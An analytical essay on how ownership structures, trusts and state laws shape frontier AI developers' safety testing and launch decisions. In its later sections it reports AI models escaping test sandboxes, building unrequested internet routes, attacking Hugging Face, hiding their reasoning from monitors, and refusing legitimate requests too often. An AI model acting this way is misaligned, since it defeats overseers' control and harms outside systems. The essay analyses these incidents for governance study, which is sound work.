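In other industries, foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for decades. Fried and Reiter divide these companies into two groups. Some have no outside investors. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser. At the engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares but has no control, and a separate trust holds about 93% of the votes. The clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a purpose trust, the same kind of trust that Anthropic uses, and the rest to a nonprofit.

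The Hershey Company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but their foundations have much the same interest in profit as those investors. The trust that controls Hershey has about 80% of the votes and exists to pay for a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they let Hershey's directors put other goals ahead of profit. Novo Nordisk's foundation needs the company's dividends to fund medical research.

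No leading AI developer has adopted foundation ownership in full. OpenAI comes closest: a foundation appoints its directors but owns only about a quarter of its shares. A developer owned like Bosch would have no shareholders pressing it to launch, but it would have to pay for computing out of profits, donations or loans. OpenAI gave up on donations in 2019 because they were too small. A developer owned like Hershey could raise money from investors, but its foundation would lose income whenever a model was late. Foundation ownership protects testing only if the foundation has a mission that includes safety and can manage without the profits from the next launch.

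### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission was sharply at odds with the investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly for social causes. By 1999, its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-seat board on which it filled two seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the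 business.

The arrangement worked quietly for about 20 years. By the board's account, the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected.

The open conflict began in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. It would not renew Avi Zinger's license to make and sell its ice cream in Israel, which expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. The chief executive had added a sentence to the announcement promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned the promise.

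At least half a dozen American states then told their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings. New York's fund held $111 million of the shares. Fried and Reiter put the fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever had published disappointing results at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from the dispute.

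Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the West Bank, under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name. The board had tried to end sales in the West Bank, but the settlement allowed them to continue. The board sued Unilever that July and settled in December. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring the board's statements, which Unilever denies.

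Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum set a nine-year limit on directors' terms and applied it to time already served, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The judge held that the 2000 merger agreement did not let the independent directors sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors, though they could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and indicated that it would replace its charitable foundation,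 according to Wells-Spackman's *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (2026). Cohen says the company appointed the new directors improperly and that its leaders are undermining the social mission. A company spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement.

### The case for guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter think the risk of guardians doing too much goes beyond OpenAI, because nobody can dismiss guardians or reward them with a bonus for doing the job well. A company can measure profit and pay a manager for it, but it cannot measure benefit to humanity in the same way. In the worst outcome, which they call "double trouble", guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They see this at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

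Fried and Reiter therefore prefer a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders dismiss the guardians. Anthropic had such a rule in May 2026, when they wrote the paper. Guardians who know they can be dismissed would still push the company toward its mission but would be less likely to start a fight that destroys it. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would use the switch to stop guardians from preventing a real catastrophe, because shareholders would fear public criticism or government intervention. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

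Three companies are very little evidence. If the kill switch made no difference and two of the three arrangements failed for unrelated reasons, the one with the switch would still survive one time in three. Anthropic's trust was also less than three years old when they wrote, whereas Ben & Jerry's went two decades without an open conflict. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if Anthropic's worked "for 10 or 15 years".

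Another explanation for the Ben & Jerry's case is that the directors had a public veto but no operational control, which probably made things worse. They could announce a decision, but Unilever controlled the staff and most of the contracts needed to carry it out. With more power, they might have achieved what they wanted, at an even higher cost to Unilever, and with less they might never have made the announcement. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

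One failure was a boycott and the other was the dismissal of a chief executive, so neither involved a delayed product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members investors cannot remove, did the job that matters most for safety testing when it asked for its two delays, and it did so without any visible crisis. At Ben & Jerry's, the directors also seem to have changed a decision about the Waterbury factory by objecting in private.

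A guardian whom investors can remove has a different weakness, because the threat of removal grows with the cost of a delay. Suppose Anthropic's shareholders could dismiss the trustees and would do so over any decision that cost them more than 1% of the company's value, or $15 billion at the offer price. A 30-day delay costing $550 million would not put the trustees at risk. A long halt that let competitors take a tenth of the company's value would cost $150 billion, and the trustees would probably give way. The shareholders' power to dismiss trustees would do little harm to ordinary testing, but it could prevent a much longer halt in the rare case where the danger called for one.

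Fried and Reiter answer that investors would hold back if humanity were really in danger, but this assumes that investors could recognize the danger. The people deciding on a launch usually have an ambiguous test result and colleagues who disagree about it. Investors who have already lost money would be tempted to believe the more reassuring interpretation, and they would bear only a fraction of the harm if they were wrong.

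Anthropic has since moved away from the approach Fried and Reiter recommend, because removing the trustees now requires the founders and employees to act together. Employees understand the AI models better than a pension fund does, so they might recognize a danger sooner, but no dispute has yet tested how they would vote.

### What state laws require

Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two developers have guardians of any kind, competitors without them will take the profitable projects that the cautious companies give up. Laws can avoid this by binding all large developers at once.

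California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using very large computing power, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a danger of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

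The law does not list any tests, set a minimum time for testing, or require the state's permission before a launch. A company that stopped testing after one week would be breaking the law if its framework had promised two weeks, but not if it had promised one. The fine for each violation is at most $1 million, or about 0.2% of the $550 million that a month's delay costs in the earlier example. The fine alone would not persuade a company to wait, though the publicity might.

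New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

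MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, and until then the public depends largely on what companies publish about themselves and on employees who speak up. An annual audit could reveal that a developer had skipped a test, but by then the model might have been in use for months.

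These laws apply equally to Google, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, regardless of who controls their boards. A company like Safe Superintelligence could build a dangerous system before it earns enough revenue to face the strictest duties.

### Why Strine wants outside regulation

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who spent much of his career applying the state's company law, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that society should not rely on companies to restrain themselves over AI. Makers of tobacco, asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids also sold harmful products for profit, he notes, and their shareholders often kept their gains even when the companies never paid for all the damage. He expects large investors to keep pressing for quick returns. He compares the result to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players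 commit fouls by the second half.

Strine's main proposal is strict liability, at least at first. A company would have to pay for harm its AI caused even if the victim could not show that the company had been careless. Ignorance of how the system worked would be no defense. Later, courts might excuse a company that could prove its AI was safer and more reliable than human decisions alone.

In the 30-day example, strict liability would make waiting the more profitable choice if the company had to pay for the whole harm, so even a conventional board that thought only of shareholders would wait. But a company cannot pay more than it has. One worth $12 billion would lose at most $12 billion in a disaster, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point would be worth no more than $60 million to its shareholders. Strine would make investors pay when the company could not. That would be a radical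 change to limited liability, and it would probably make it much harder for small developers to raise money.

Strine also wants better boards. Audit committees already have too much to do, so he recommends a separate committee of directors who understand the company's main technology and the harm it could cause. He says directors should see the AI working and keep asking questions until they get clear answers, and that employees' pay should not depend on sales alone. A conventional corporation could do all of this without becoming a PBC. Strine does not discuss whether PBC status would help.

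Regulation and internal oversight make up for some of each other's weaknesses. California's law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but lets the company decide how demanding that framework is. A board or trust that cares about safety can insist on a strict one, and the law then gives later chief executives a stronger reason to follow it. The law also gives every large developer some of the same duties, so a careful company is at less of a disadvantage against its competitors. An independent committee can act on a worrying test result the day before a launch, when a regulator may not know the model exists.

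Combining guardians with state enforcement can also go wrong. A company that faces fines for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less, and guardians might become less careful because they assume the state is watching. Neither problem seems serious enough to justify giving up either safeguard, since current laws do not let any state official hold back a model and most developers have no guardians.

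The table compares seven developers. Large developers must also publish whatever state law requires.

| Developer | Who can delay a release | Who can remove them | Whose money is at stake | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its chief executive and Alphabet's | Alphabet's management and board, which Page and Brin control through their votes | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's accounts, a safety framework and model reports |
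| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes | Zuckerberg and other shareholders | Meta's accounts and a safety framework |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk | Nobody without his votes | Musk and SpaceX's other shareholders | A safety framework and some model reports |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever | Not publicly known | Founders, staff and private investors | Almost nothing |
| Thinking Machines | Murati | Reportedly nobody without her agreement | Founders, staff and private investors | Very little |
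| Anthropic | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board; the trustees in some cases | The board for officers; the trust for four of seven directors | Founders, staff and other shareholders, but not the trustees | Accounts, the prospectus, the trust agreement and system cards |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the board, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board for the chief executive; the foundation for the board and the committee | Staff, Microsoft, other investors and the foundation | The agreement with California and system cards, but not the contract behind the committee's approval right |

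## What developers did when testing and launch dates collided

OpenAI gave testers only days to evaluate some models in 2024 and 2025, but it delayed others for safety reasons, including Astra in August 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos model off general sale for about two months in 2026, shortly after dropping a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Outsiders rarely learn who argued for what in these decisions. Anthropic's trustees reportedly encouraged the limit on Mythos, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice delayed models whose names are not public. No director of either company is publicly known to have cited the balancing requirement.

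### OpenAI's shortened tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had been given about a week to test it for catastrophic risks because the company wanted to keep its launch date. Windows Central reported that OpenAI had planned the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A week may be enough to run a set of prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected results.

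In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough. Staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, while the $300 billion company was under pressure to release them quickly, according to ChainCatcher's summary of the report, *British media* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" comes from a tester who thought OpenAI should have been getting more careful as its models improved.

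OpenAI said it had automated much of the testing. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, who then led the company's safety systems, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain part of the cut in testing time, since a computer can repeat existing tests on a new model in hours. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the cut, because OpenAI used part of those six months to improve the model's behavior.

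Two other complaints had less to do with time. A former technical employee criticized OpenAI for testing unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints, and then releasing a later version. OpenAI replied that the tested and released versions were nearly identical. Critics also wanted more fine-tuning tests, in which testers train a model further on specialized material to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. OpenAI had reported one such result in biology for GPT-4o but none for its newer models. These tests take longer than questioning a finished model, so a company in a hurry is likely to drop them first.

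OpenAI was not yet a PBC in May 2024 or April 2025. A nonprofit controlled it, and the company was legally required to put its mission before profit, a stronger duty than a PBC's balancing requirement. If the reports are right, testers had too little time despite that duty. By April 2025, the Safety and Security Committee had authority over releases and could have demanded more time. It is not publicly known whether the committee discussed the shorter tests.

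### Exceptions for careless rivals

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk AI system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

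Suppose OpenAI normally requires filters that stop 95% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and a competitor launches an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. Under the clause, OpenAI might release its own model with filters that stop 70%. Criminals could already use the competitor's model, so the extra harm might be small. Two developers with the same clause could not keep weakening their filters in response to each other, because each would have to keep its filters stricter than the other's. But both could lower their standards almost to those of the least careful developer in the market. OpenAI is not publicly known to have used the clause.

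Anthropic made a broader change to its safety framework on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier version required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally", but will try to follow them when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

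Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. In its announcement, the company also said that the science of testing had proved less conclusive than it expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory study could help settle the question, but stronger models were available by the time one finished. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign governments "currently not possible".

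Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, and commercial pressure was part of its explanation too. It cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that pausing alone made no sense while competitors raced ahead.

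In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reads the change as the end of firm barriers to releasing a model. He thinks Anthropic will now release a model whenever it convinces itself that the benefits exceed the risks. But he would rather see a company abandon a commitment openly than quietly edit it just before a launch, and he thinks a company that won't keep a promise should say so early.

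Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a company that slows down alone does much less for safety than a common rule would. But the old promise helped anyone inside Anthropic who wanted to wait, because they could point to a published rule that investors had known about when they bought their shares. Now they have to argue for waiting from scratch, and colleagues can quote the company's stated view that pausing alone might make the world less safe.

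No finished model was waiting for a decision in February, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the change does not show the company cutting a test short. But in its policy, Anthropic uses the language of its legal purpose to defend continuing development, arguing that careful developers would lose their ability to "advance the public benefit" if they paused. A PBC's directors could use the same reasoning to satisfy the balancing requirement.

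According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that two conventional companies, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, as had Anthropic and OpenAI. Competition explains this pattern better than legal form does.

### Alleged breaches in 2026

OpenAI had been a PBC for about three months when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. The company was trying to regain its lead in AI programming tools. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that rating against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had launched without these safeguards and so had broken California's new law, which requires developers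 to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for working independently.

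OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company published its clarification in the safety report released with the model. A company that decides what its rules mean on launch day has a strong incentive to choose the reading that permits the launch. Agreement from OpenAI's internal advisory group also does not replace approval by the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI's reply did not mention. California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating.

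On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC over a different failure, the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored signs that they had escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

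OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards OpenAI had produced since July. The court has not yet ruled on Bonta's claims, and no particular launch date is known to have caused the failures.

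Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up any profits from the alleged violations, either of which could cost far more. He brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to conventional corporations.

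### What Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos

Anthropic made its clearest commercial sacrifice in April 2026, when it limited access to Mythos to selected organizations. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated computer system and send a message. Mythos did so, then built a route to the wider internet, which nobody had asked it to do.

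In June, Anthropic released a safer version to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost by restricting access to Mythos, but its growth figures allow a rough estimate. Revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters, to about $17 billion, so second-quarter revenue was about $3.9 billion a month. If general access to Mythos would have added 10% to that, as in the earlier example of a 30-day delay, two months of restriction cost about $770 million.

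The true cost was probably lower, because the selected organizations could pay for access and Anthropic could use the computing power it saved for its other products. The restriction also advertised the model's capabilities shortly before the company planned to sell shares. A serious attack using Mythos could have ruined that sale. Anthropic's caution therefore served its business as well as the public, though the company could not have been sure of this when it turned customers away.

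Customers also complained about the safeguards on the June release. Anthropic at first required business customers to let it store their data so that it could check for misuse. Customers objected to this and to how often the models refused legitimate requests. Mowshowitz lists the data rule among several reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter, along with disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI.

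Anthropic eased these safeguards at the start of September, when it was about to publish its prospectus. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's updated models would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. The company also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing the data. Fewer interruptions could be an improvement if most of the earlier ones had been false alarms. But the percentages do not show how many dangerous requests the new filters miss, so it is unclear from them whether Anthropic engineered better filters or made a concession to customers.

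A developer can benefit from a model without releasing it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model, which it called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos in some respects, and that it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and other work.

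In the summer of 2026, testing itself put outsiders at risk. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to real computer systems during tests, both companies paused some evaluations to add monitoring, Fortune (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The suspension protects other people's systems. Its main drawback is that it may make tests less realistic, since customers' models do use the internet. It is not known to have delayed a launch.

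### OpenAI's delays in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, a week before its planned launch. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks and for reviewing high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. It was the model's second delay that summer. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong competing model hours before Altman's announcement.

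OpenAI released the model in August 2025. It lost some attention and goodwill among programmers because of the delay, but little direct revenue, since the model was free. It also had an unusually strong reason to wait, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI still had its old structure at the time. This may have been one of the two delays that the committee requested, but no public information connects it to those requests.

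The delay to Astra affected OpenAI's most important product. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and told the White House that the release would be late. Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. OpenAI had not published the original launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay.

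OpenAI says the stricter rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. It had to keep many research tasks on hold until it could move them to safer systems, and it did not restart its largest training run until 28 August.

OpenAI also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). The company has not said whether it had planned to sell the model.

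Some of the burden of Astra's safeguards fell on customers. At launch, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might stop legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that a flagged task ends for companies that build Astra into their own software.

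Astra did much better than its predecessor in the tests OpenAI published before the launch. The company gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead, as had happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The extra weeks may have contributed to this result, but OpenAI also credits research that began long before.

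Caution made business sense for OpenAI that August. Alabama's attorney general was investigating the company, and several states had jointly demanded an explanation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Several senior safety staff had left, including Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). A second incident with a more capable model could also have wrecked the company's plans to sell shares.

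OpenAI's framework also required safeguards for a model at this level, so management would have broken the company's published rules by ignoring the test results. The same month, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, although it raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models from "very low" to "low". OpenAI, which had the weaker reputation for safety and had just caused the more serious incident, did stop some of its training.

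### What is known about the role of legal form

| Episode | Legal form | Known role of the balancing requirement, trust or committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tested in about a week, May 2024 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | None; OpenAI formed the committee later that month |
| Testers given days, April 2025 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | None known, though the committee had authority over releases |
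| Open-weight model delayed, July 2025 | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit | None known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex released, February 2026 | PBC under a nonprofit | None known |
| Pause commitment removed, February 2026 | PBC with a trust | None known, though the new policy appeals to "the public benefit" |
| Mythos restricted, April 2026 | PBC with a trust | Trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction |
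| Astra delayed, August 2026 | PBC under a nonprofit | None known |

"None known" is weak evidence that a safeguard had no effect. Boards meet in private, so outsiders cannot tell when a director cites the public benefit. Ellen Aprill, the expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays only because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and Zico Kolter had to testify. Anthropic has faced no comparable trial, so its trustees could have intervened just as often without the public knowing.

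Two of these cases offer more direct evidence that a safeguard failed. OpenAI's legal duty to put its mission before profit did not stop it from limiting GPT-4o's testing to a week, if the Washington Post's sources are right. Anthropic's PBC status and trust did not keep its pause commitment in place. Neither case shows that the people with authority tried to intervene and failed. Anthropic's trustees may have agreed with its reasons for the change, and OpenAI's nonprofit directors may not have known how short the tests were.

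The cases where developers held back are just as hard to attribute to legal form. A conventional board could have approved the limits on Mythos and the delay to Astra as good for shareholders in the long run. In these episodes, no company clearly gave up money it did not expect to recover.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). These models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Some staff think researchers can solve the problem,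 while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Researchers and other employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who similarly said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

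OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited its delay of a recent model's training while it improved security. In these responses, neither company ruled out releasing the models that worry the staff.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The sources also feared what might be decided in the future and did not say that an executive had already overruled a failed test. But many employees of both companies own shares, and Anthropic's shares had been trading for only five days when the report appeared. People who warn that their employer's best products may never go on sale risk lowering the value of their own shares, which makes the warning more credible.

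Both companies are debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use. They could then earn money without a general release by selling narrower products built with those models, for example in science or business software. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff would still be working with systems they could not reliably control.

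Internal use could also bypass some of the checks that apply to a launch. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, or if the model carries out large-scale research without human direction. OpenAI's committee has authority over development as well as release, but when a model has no launch date, committee members have no obvious point at which to ask for more testing.

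## Whether safety records differ by legal form

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two PBCs among the leading AI developers, rank first and second in a prominent rating of AI companies' safety practices. Google DeepMind, which belongs to a conventional corporation, is close behind OpenAI and has the same grade as both PBCs for risk assessment, the part of the rating closest to testing. The differences among conventional developers are also larger than the difference between the two groups' averages. The rating mostly measures what companies publish, so it is weak evidence of how thoroughly they test.

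### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford.

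The experts graded six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), the institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

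| Developer | Legal form | Controlling party | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | Its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | PBC | OpenAI Foundation | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Conventional | Alphabet, where Page and Brin hold most votes | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Conventional | Zuckerberg | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
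| Z.ai | Conventional (China) | Its founders and other shareholders | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Conventional (China) | Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | Conventional | Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | Conventional (China) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Conventional (France) | Its founders and investors | 0.33 | F | F |

The two PBCs average 2.47 and the seven conventional companies average 0.93, but four of those seven are Chinese or French and work under different laws and customs of disclosure. The three with American owners average 1.33, which is 1.14 points below the PBCs. The difference within that group is larger, as Google DeepMind scored 1.36 points more than xAI. OpenAI's score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

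Risk assessment covers whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to draw them out of a model, and whether outsiders can test the model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. OpenAI was slightly ahead because it used a broader set of tests and a wider range of outside testers.

The three companies differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. One of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. A company can therefore earn a higher grade for its structure even if that structure has never affected its safety testing. The ranking would still be the same without the governance grades, with scores of roughly 2.6 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind.

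### What the grades leave out

None of the 37 indicators counts the days or hours a company spends on testing. Several, such as those on watermarks for AI-generated content, users' privacy and military contracts, have little to do with testing. Companies also get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

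The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their scores by giving the experts more evidence. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire.

The index is partly meant to reward disclosure. The Future of Life Institute says competition may reward profits over safety, and it wants public comparisons to put reputational pressure on companies. But a company can respond to that pressure by writing better documents without giving its testers more time.

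The evidence also ends before some of the most important events of 2026, so they didn't affect the grades. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic reported in October that its own models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

### Two narrower ratings

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify risks, which thresholds they set, how they plan to reduce the risks and who is responsible. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. OpenAI earned its high rank while it was still a capped-profit company under a nonprofit, before it became a PBC.

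The Future of Life Institute's seven experts grade companies' safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators. They ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI had ranked Meta higher a year earlier. Both the frameworks and the graders had changed in between, so a difference of a few points between two companies is weak evidence that one company's framework is better.

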